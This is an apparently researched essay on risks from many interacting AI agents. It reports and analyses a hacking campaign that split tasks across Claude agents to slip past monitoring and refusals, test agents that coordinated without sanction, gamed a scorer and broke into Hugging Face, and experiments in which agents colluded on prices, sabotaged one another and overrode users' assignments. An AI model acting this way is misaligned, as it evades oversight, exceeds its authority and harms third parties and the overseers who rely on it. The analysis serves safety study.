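These studies mostly measure wrong answers rather than breaches, which may follow a different pattern. Some models also make quite different mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although a group of other models averaged 0.90. The closest evidence about breaches comes from the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, in which attacks that beat the best-defended model often worked on all the others. This shows that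 models from different companies can share a weakness, but the evidence comes from a small selection of unusually strong attacks.

AI systems may make the same errors more often in unfamiliar situations. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the average correlation between six models' forecasting errors was 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events. Among the four Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. These increases may partly reflect cautious guesses by all the models and events that surprise everybody. Still, a catastrophe would probably involve unfamiliar circumstances, so correlations measured on familiar tests may underestimate how correlated the systems' errors would be in one.

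### When agreement is useful

Agreement among AI systems is an advantage when their shared judgement is correct. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When information was accurate, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of AI traders grew.

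The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which said the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and told them to trade on a lower one. The traders now pushed the price away from its true value. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Each simulated market used only one model, so these results do not show how a mixture of models would have behaved.

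Adding traders cannot remove an error that they share. If each agent's error has variance *σ*² and the average correlation is *ρ*, the variance of the average of *N* agents' errors is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Only the first term shrinks as *N* grows. In a separate test of seven models in 64 trading scenarios, one model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010. By the formula, ten agents would bring the variance down to about 0.011, and a million would bring it down to about 0.010. Ross and colleagues also found that the correlation was higher among more capable models, and that having the same provider made no significant difference. Seven models are a small sample, and the pattern may not hold outside finance.

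### Safeguards that miss the same things

Correlated failures also limit how much layers of protection help a single system. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and the last nine techniques add no protection.

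Dung and Mai then compared seven ways of training or designing safe AI with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three inexpensive approaches rely respectively on human ratings, ratings by another AI, and supervision of a stronger model by a weaker one. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training. These judgements are exploratory and were not measured, but they give a reason to doubt that using all three approaches would provide three separate layers of defence.

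Safeguards around agents can also fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an agent may carry out an action, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI checkers each missed 10.5% of these actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

Combining different kinds of check worked much better. A set of 174 fixed rules that searched the text of each action for dangerous patterns missed 13.4% of dangerous actions on its own. Together with one AI checker, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. When Yang added the rules to panels of three AI checkers, the rules caught 1.5 to 4 times as many of the remaining dangerous actions as a fourth AI checker did, depending on whether referring an action to a human counts as stopping it.

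A safeguard's own accuracy did not predict how much it would add to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that a panel of three AI checkers had missed. The rules also did badly on unfamiliar material. In one collection they missed 53% of the dangerous actions, and the combination performed only about halfway between what full dependence and independence would predict. These tests did not include attacks adapted to the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and would then only need to get past the AI checker.

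## What groups of agents can do that single agents cannot

Agents that share a flaw can fail together even if they never communicate. When agents do communicate, they can also do things as a group that none of them would or could do alone, so a developer that tests agents one at a time may miss these behaviors.

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that many safety properties do not compose, meaning that a group can lack them even when every member has them. A group may resist correction even if each member accepts it, and it may have dangerous abilities that no member has. Some limits on individual agents do carry over to the group. If ten agents can each spend at most $100, the group can spend at most $1,000. But suppose a firm's agents need a manager's approval only for purchases above $5,000. Four agents could each buy a $4,000 part of the same machine, and the firm would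 spend $16,000 without anyone's approval even though every agent obeyed the rule.

### Two agents and one off switch

An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good has a reason to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this mathematically in 2017 using an "off-switch game", in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The unsure agent has a reason to wait because the person can stop a harmful action. That reason is weaker if the person often makes mistakes.

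Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a single agent waits. Let *μ* be the value it expects the action to have, *σ* its uncertainty about that value, and *β* how erratic the person's decisions are. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the agent prefers to wait when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*)

When *σ* and *β* are both 1, the limit is 0.5. At that *β*, the person approves an action worth +1 about 73% of the time and one worth −1 about 27% of the time.

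They then put two agents under one overseer, a marketing manager. Each agent controls an advertising campaign. It expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, so each agent would ask the manager if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Agent 1 expects the following results:

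| Agent 1's choice | If agent 2 scraps its campaign | If agent 2 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Ask the manager | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| Scrap the campaign | 0 | −0.48 |

Without agent 2, agent 1 would do slightly better by asking the manager than by launching. But if agent 2 launches and agent 1 asks, the manager can run campaign 2 alone, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 can prevent this by launching too. Agent 1 also prefers to launch if agent 2 asks (0.41 against 0.39), and agent 2's best response is then to launch as well. The only stable pair of choices is for both to launch, overriding the manager.

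Agrawal and colleagues proved that this cannot happen, however many agents there are, if the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values. A small departure from that sum can be enough to make it possible. For example, an agent that expects a value of 0.4 from its action is corrigible alone, but a fixed bonus of 0.15 for acting together raises the expected value to 0.55, which is over the limit.

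It is unclear how often real agents would meet these conditions. The two agents in the model choose simultaneously, cannot talk, never revise their beliefs and can override the off switch. They also start very close to the limit. If they expected 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the same formulas imply that each would rather ask even if the other launched. Agents further from the limit may therefore stay corrigible even when other agents are present.

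In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave a simpler case, in which the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. Two nations' cyber-defence systems each get 6 points if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system can expect more points from acting than from waiting only if it estimates that the other is more than two-thirds likely to act.

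### Espionage in harmless-looking parts

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude divide the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and passed these to other Claude agents. This got them past both Anthropic's monitoring and the model's refusals, since an agent that would refuse to spy has no reason to refuse a task that looks routine.

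The campaign probably did not need multiple agents. One agent that did the same tasks in separate conversations might have been just as easy to mislead, though slower. The campaign depended on the people behind it deliberately giving each agent only part of the operation.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

No human organised the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI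 and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two months earlier, agents had begun unsanctioned coordination, meaning cooperation that their operators had not set up or allowed. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent in training could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for it. Other agents added notes, and the server became a message board. OpenAI's repairs in early July erased the board, but agents started a new one on 8 July, the day after the hacking tests resumed. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

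The agents were trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task without solving it. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a string obtained this way. The group then spent much of its effort trying to fool the scorer, and METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed on the first day by submitting the string.

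The agents had mixed motives, however. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for around 60 and solutions for around 30. An AI model made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them carefully.

The agents ran code on 41 workers, programs that process users' data in Hugging Face's live service. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents gained administrator access to a group of machines in OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

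Such agents met on the public wiki as well as on this message board. There may be fewer agents than the 3,700 names on the wiki, since one agent can use several names. But the wiki messages make it less likely that the coordination was specific to one server or one test.

### What caused it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, and some agents had earned high scores by cheating. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment, and the training reinforced this.

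The agents had a reason to cheat because some of their tasks were impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many of them had no legitimate solution, because the flaw that the agent had to use could not produce the required string. The agents also had unusually large reasoning budgets and rarely gave up.

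Agents also adopted goals from one another. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams and believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to be alone. One agent paused because the attack would harm real infrastructure outside its task. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

The test also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions can make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It has since tightened isolation and monitoring.

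OpenAI has not published the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR reports that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw. This differs from telling them to leave outsiders alone, which greatly reduced attacks when Järviniemi and colleagues replayed AISI's incident. Without the full wording, it is hard to judge how readily these models would behave the same way elsewhere.

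### The agents that refused

Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system. OpenAI also describes agents that took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data, but it describes none that alerted a human.

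Refusal was rare among the agents that stayed on the board. METR looked at 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in. Agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task, but this seldom changed their behaviour. The 90% figure excludes agents that had already left the board and the many more that never found it. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 participants were at most 6% of them.

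Some of this evidence is weak. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, but that model had taken part in the attack and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, apparently only in small tests. METR is therefore less confident in its account than it would be for a simpler incident.

### How much the number added

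METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have, such as learning about the scorer. A single agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it might learn from the score. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. One coordinating agent had others recruit volunteers for these experiments, and while active it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

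The group still did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the days METR studied. METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents interfered with one another's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

A large group can gain a lot just by sharing what its members find. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of discovering how to do each step. An isolated agent has to discover all three itself, but in a group that shares everything, it is enough for each step to be discovered by at least one member.

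| Agents | Chance that at least one isolated agent succeeds | Chance that a sharing group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A long chain of steps therefore protects much less well against agents that communicate. Copies of one model may all get stuck at the same step, which would make sharing less useful than in this example. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent made the first two important discoveries and another made the third, so the group benefited from more than one member's work, though a few members contributed far more than most.

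Safeguards that cut each agent's chance of success at each step a hundredfold can make the whole attack over a thousand times less likely. If they cut that chance from 1% to 0.01%, the sharing group of 1,000 would succeed about 0.09% of the time.

Anthropic compared a cooperating group with independent agents more directly. It gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The group therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three.

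Much of the group's advantage came from where it searched. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within that code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The group also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Anthropic did not vary the size of the group, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from the number of agents rather than from the larger budget and the free choice of where to search.

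Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks than in this search. Independent agents can find a flaw in one piece of code, but an attacker may need to combine several flaws. Agents working in parallel can also do more before defenders respond.

Groups can also perform worse than a single agent. Anthropic divided facts among four agents so that the facts they shared favoured the wrong choice, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running on other models did so in 17% to 36%. Members either withheld decisive information or failed to press it once the others seemed to agree.

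### Collusion over prices

Some groups of agents cooperate well in ways that their operators or the public would not want. Anthropic placed three to eight agents with the same costs in a pricing game, where each was supposed to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such games, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

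Even after every direct channel between them was removed, the selling agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public price list. Someone who examined only one of them might think it was just keeping up with its competitors.

Collusion is usually harder with more sellers, because each has a smaller share of the joint profit and more to gain by undercutting the rest. Anthropic does not give separate results for three agents and for eight, so the experiment does not show whether collusion is also harder for larger groups of AI agents.

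### Conflict over one program

Agents can also harm one another's work when their instructions conflict. In another of its experiments, Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

Each agent had an ordinary task that would have been harmless if the agent had been working alone. But all the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, in some cases with malicious code that copied itself.

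Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict with a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, and more capable agents could do this faster.

A truce also does not guarantee that agents follow their instructions. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had assigned. This was much better than sabotage, but the agents had decided among themselves something that their users should have decided. In other episodes, agents explained the conflict and asked a human to decide.

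Training against one of these failures might encourage another. Anderson worries that agents trained to defer to a team will readily join a rogue group, and that agents trained to resist exploitation will become too attached to their own goals. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents and to run businesses, the model lied to rivals, threatened them and formed cartels in a simulated market. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

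### Whether groups become more ambitious

Anderson also argues that rogue groups of agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons:

- Formation: an agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others.
- Drift: if agents in a group occasionally acquire new goals, the more ambitious goals give them more reason to influence others, so those goals should spread further.
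- Selection: operators shut down the groups they notice, so the survivors will tend to be more persistent and better hidden, which Anderson expects to go with greater ambition.

The Hugging Face incident only partly fits the first reason. Agents did look for help after getting stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and modest tasks can be impossible too. Anderson expects that more capable agents will mostly get stuck on ambitious goals. That seems plausible if operators give them solvable tasks, but a missing file or a broken test could still lead agents with very modest aims to group together.

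Some evidence suggests that the agents' methods drifted. OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, 66 showed a broad interest in obtaining such resources. But their final goal hardly changed. Hundreds of agents broke into another company while still trying to improve a test score. The coordinating agent seemed to lose interest in the attack when its search of Hugging Face turned up nothing to help with the test.

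The agents that started the new message board in July were not survivors of the old one, although the group's return after OpenAI had wiped its records looks like selection. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use, so they may have learned the habit of using a board in training. A habit passed on this way could make future groups more likely to form without making their goals more ambitious.

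The incident is a poor test of slow changes in agents' goals. The main board opened late on 8 July, and a large share of its agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. New goals therefore had little more than three days to appear and spread. All the agents had also started with the same kind of test, which gave them an unusually strong common purpose. Agents that run for months on different tasks might drift further, or might have too little in common to form a group.

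## Whether fewer systems or more systems would be safer

Deploying fewer AI systems would give attackers fewer openings and agents fewer partners for unsanctioned coordination. But it would also remove potential defenders, since AI systems can find flaws before attackers do, detect intrusions and resist another system that tries to take control.

The strongest argument for fewer systems concerns the number of organisations that hold a dangerous model's weights. Suppose five companies each hold such a model, and each has an independent 5% chance a year of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 23%. If the companies merged into a single project with the same security, the chance would be 5%. More thieves would then target that project, but they would have to raise the chance of theft from 5% to 23% to cancel out the benefit.

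Each holder also decides whether to publish the weights, who may use the model and what it may do. A holder with perfect security could still make these decisions badly, so each additional holder adds another chance of a mistake.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. A harmful action goes ahead if a single person overestimates its value, and this becomes more likely as more people are able to act. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

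Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to release one has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 64% with 20. The formula is the same as for independent breaches, but nobody has to be careless, malicious or even biased, because the model is released if even the most optimistic developer alone thinks it safe.

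In the mathematical version, the action has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

When the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an action worth −1 looks good to any one person 16% of the time, and to at least one of four people about half the time. The 5% in the example corresponds to an action worth about −1.6. The curse is worst for mildly harmful actions because they are the easiest to misjudge.

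In practice, developers' errors are correlated because developers read the same research and often run similar tests. If this shared evidence accounted for half the variance of each developer's error, the chance that at least one of 20 developers releases the model would fall from 64% to about 34%, which is still nearly seven times the risk with one developer.

However, having many judges is harmful only if any one of them can act alone. If the same five developers had to decide by majority, and their errors were independent, they would wrongly release the model about 0.1% of the time, much less often than one developer deciding alone. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, the average of many estimates tends to improve as a group grows, while the highest estimate gets worse. Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, because one overly pessimistic developer could block a release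 that would do a lot of good.

Developers could also correct for the curse without talking to one another, by requiring a higher estimated value before acting. In the paper's example, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. If four developers used the threshold of 1, the chance that any of them released a model worth −1 would fall from about 50% to 9%, and a model worth +1 would still be released 94% of the time. But each developer would have to know roughly how many others there were and trust them to follow the same rule. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggested leaving the decision to the group or to an existing institution. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, although it would ignore everyone else's judgement.

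*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the name and observes that people tend to mention the argument when they want to stop somebody else from acting. The model makes no assumption about how often proposed actions are harmful, so if most releases are beneficial and developers can reverse the bad ones, letting anyone act may do more good than harm. The argument is strongest for releases that could be catastrophic and that nobody can undo.

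### Open weights and the number of holders

Publishing a model's weights expands access to it more widely and more permanently than any other decision about who may use it. Before publication, the developer can monitor users and cut them off. Afterwards, anyone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it unobserved. They can also share copies, so nobody can reliably count how many people have the model, and the developer cannot later reduce that number.

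Open models are now close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average lag of about four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Its own estimate, based on the length of tasks models can complete, is 4.4 months.

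This greatly limits how much a policy of limiting AI to a few holders can achieve by itself. If governments merged all the closed developers into one project but left open models alone, everyone would probably have access to a model about as capable as the project's current one within three to six months. Mozilla notes that Washington debated banning open models in 2026 and decided against it. A ban in one country would also not bind developers elsewhere, including the Chinese company behind Kimi.

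A lag of a few months could still be valuable if defenders used it well. The lag may also be longer for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pandemic weapon, because general scores do not measure them and a developer may leave dangerous material out of a model's training. But if a single misuse could be catastrophic, the first release of an open model with such an ability is a concern, because the number of people and organizations holding such a model could rise from a handful to many thousands in a day.

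Some people use open models through a hosting company instead of downloading the weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. It also reports that Fireworks, one such host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. A host can watch for misuse and refuse customers, which gives it some control over what its users do, but it has no control over people who download the weights and run them privately.

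### One project or several

Merging the leading developers would be the most radical way to reduce the number of holders. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, considers merging Western artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The note finds the effects very unclear but tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good.

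One reason to merge AI projects is to reduce competition. Companies have an incentive to release products before their rivals do, which can lead them to neglect safety or refuse to pause when a pause would be most useful. A single Western project would have no Western rivals, although teams inside it might still compete. But rivals also examine one another's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible, so a merger would remove some good incentives too. Regulation might reduce the harmful competition without a merger.

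Pooling computing power might give the United States a larger lead over China and therefore more time to slow down later. But it might also prompt China to pool its own resources, and a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause. A large bureaucracy could also offset some of the speed gained from the extra computing power.

Merging projects would have a similarly uncertain effect on the risk of theft. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money and government help to protect them. However, according to Forethought, some parts of the attack surface, such as separate security systems, grow with the number of projects, while others, such as staff and buildings, grow with total size. A very large project could therefore have a bigger attack surface than several small ones. It would also be a more attractive target,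 and serious attacks might begin before its defences were ready.

A merged project's better security would probably keep out most criminals and less capable states, but China has far greater resources and would have a stronger reason to steal from a project built to outcompete it. A merger could therefore reduce the spread of dangerous models without making theft by China less likely. Forethought also thinks the US government could provide or demand strong security at several companies, which would achieve some of the benefit without a merger. It acknowledges that it may be wrong, and that security good enough to stop theft might be feasible at only one project.

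The main argument against merging is that it would concentrate power. With several developers, customers can turn to a competitor, and independent experts have the knowledge and motive to expose wrongdoing. A single developer could keep its best systems for itself or for the government. A small group could use those systems to seize power, perhaps after secretly training them to be loyal to the group. Lawmakers could require the project to sell access and submit to outside checks, but Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project became very powerful. Without competitors forcing it to sell its products to survive, the project would have only a legal duty to do so, which politicians could later remove.

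A single project would also risk a common-cause failure, because a hidden flaw in its training method would affect every copy of its model, and there would be no independent model to compare against. Having several companies build models protects against this less than one might expect, because their models already share many errors.

The conclusion depends on how the danger of AI systems with the wrong goals compares with the danger of concentrated power. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from such systems below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. It has not modelled the trade-off. Someone who thinks such a disaster is much more likely, and that a merger would substantially reduce the risk, could reasonably accept more concentrated power. Forethought thinks the quality of a project's governance matters more than whether there is one project or several. Its *International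 AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how desirable a project run jointly by several governments would be, but describes most of that work as unfinished.

### A balance of power between AI systems

Several AI systems might also keep one another in check. If one of them tried to take control, others of similar ability could expose it, block its access or defend what it was trying to seize. If a single dominant system had the wrong goals, the world would not have this protection.

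An online essay, *Don’t put all your eggs in one basket*, explains when releasing several AI systems is worth the extra risk. Suppose a cook has to carry 50 eggs in one large basket or five small ones, making a separate trip for each basket, and each trip has a 5% chance of a fall that breaks every egg in the basket. If the cook needs only 30 eggs, five baskets deliver enough 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the large one. If the cook needs all 50, five baskets succeed only 77% of the time. Likewise, more AI systems are safer if the good ones can make up for a bad one, and more dangerous if a single bad one is enough to cause a disaster.

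The essay then considers developers who must soon release an AI that can improve itself. Releasing only the best candidate makes sense if the others could not stop a rogue system with more than a small lead, if a system can pull ahead before the others notice, and if the weaker candidates would add more danger than useful help. The speed of improvement is especially important. If the others take a month to notice, a system that doubles its abilities every week will be 16 times as capable by then. One that takes a year to double its abilities will be only 6% more capable, and the others could probably still resist it.

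Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, has argued for using many AI systems with limited tasks instead of one general system with lasting goals. One system might design machine parts while others look for security flaws or propose plans that people can choose between. None would need to run the world, even if each was extremely capable at its task. Drexler also thinks people could use such systems to strengthen defences before a hostile AI appeared, so that even if it was very good at planning, it might lack the resources to carry out its plans.

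Yudkowsky objects that very intelligent systems would notice if they could all do better by cooperating with one another than by playing the roles people had given them. The rivalry that people were relying on would then disappear. Drexler replies that collusion is avoidable, because it becomes harder as the systems differ more in knowledge and roles. He claims only that some sets of systems would not collude, so an example of a set that did would not refute him. But a proof that safe combinations exist would do little to reduce the risk if companies built other combinations because they were cheaper.

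Large numbers could also make a conspiracy harder to keep secret. If each member has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, a conspiracy of 20 stays secret 36% of the time and one of 100 only 0.6%. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since a single dissenter is enough to prevent the harm.

The Hugging Face attack is discouraging evidence on whether adding agents makes it more likely that one will alert a human. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI described none that did so. If each agent had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting someone, there would have been less than a 0.1% chance that none did. Each agent's chance must have been much lower, or their decisions must have been strongly correlated. Nearly all of them ran on one model and shared a goal, and it is unclear whether they had an easy way to contact anyone. A mixture of models with different tasks might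 have been more likely to include one that alerted a human.

Keeping several systems evenly matched can also conflict with limiting how many organisations hold the weights of powerful models. To stop one project from pulling far ahead, Forethought suggests making the leader sell cheap access to nearly its best models and sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Both measures would strengthen rivals, but selling weights would also give more organisations models that could be stolen from them or that they could misjudge releasing. If powerful AI systems fought one another, they might damage the power grids and computer networks that people depend on, whichever side won.

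### Whether defence grows as fast as attack

The claim that more AI would help defenders is easier to test in computer security, where both sides search for the same flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, the change often favours attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model starts with a program that has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random, and defenders fix whatever they find. The attackers can use only flaws that the defenders have missed. The expected number of these, *S*, is the number of flaws the attackers find multiplied by the share the defenders miss:

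*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

This holds until one side has found all *N* flaws. For a program with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Share that defenders miss | Flaws only attackers know |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones. If both increase their effort, attackers gain more flaws to use, while defenders mostly fix flaws that no attacker had found. Once defenders have found half the flaws, further increases on both sides start to help defenders, because attackers increasingly find flaws that are already fixed. The threshold is still half if one side has a larger budget, as long as the ratio between the budgets stays the same.

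Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of land invasions. An attacker can concentrate its troops on a gap in a thinly held border, but the gaps close once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce the pattern. A fully defended point must be safe, the defender must eventually be able to cover every point, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps before then, and the attacker must gain something of value from success at any one point.

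Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. If each defensive missile has a 90% chance of stopping its target, and each side has ten missiles, one attacking missile will get through on average. If each side has 1,000, an average of 100 will get through. Using two defensive missiles per attacking missile would cut the share that gets through from 10% to 1%, so defenders could still win if their numbers grew faster than the attackers', but not if both grew at the same rate.

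AI systems face attacks of both types. A fixed software flaw is usually gone for good, as in the table. Resistance to prompt injection is more like missile defence, because training makes a model refuse most malicious instructions but leaves some chance that the next one will work. OpenAI's training against automated attacks cut the success rate of one class of attack by about 90%, but attackers who made ten times as many attempts would regain most of their lost successes. More AI on both sides is therefore better for the security of ordinary software than for the security of the agents themselves.

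Several assumptions make the software model too favourable to defenders. It assumes that no new flaws appear, although AI agents now write a great deal of code. If the number of flaws doubles whenever both sides double their efforts, defenders never pass the turning point, and the number of flaws known only to attackers also doubles. The model also assumes that finding a flaw means fixing it on every machine, but many operators install updates late or never. And if one usable flaw could cause a catastrophe, finding most of them is not enough, because even when each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, attackers can expect to know about one that defenders missed.

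Defenders also have some advantages. Because models tend to work in similar ways, attackers and defenders who search with AI tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would leave attackers with fewer flaws that only they know about. One fix can also protect every copy of a program, so defending each machine takes less work as more machines run the program. Operators who each ran a different program would lose that benefit, although they would be less likely to fail together.

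Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source projects gives a rough idea of the current balance between attackers and defenders. Its cooperating group of agents found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. If the group had worked for defenders and the independent agents for attackers, the defenders would have fixed 57% of the flaws the attackers found, leaving nine. That 57% is just past the turning point in the model. But the group had a much larger budget, and 21 flaws are a small sample. Attackers using a different AI model might also have found flaws that overlapped less with the defenders'.

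Timing may matter as much as total effort. If defenders get the best closed models first and comparable open models follow about four months later, defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws while many attackers have weaker tools. Defenders lose this advantage if attackers steal the closed model, get access to it under false names, or wait for the open models and then attack systems whose operators never update. They would also lose it if the closed developers published their best models immediately.

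### Adding more guards

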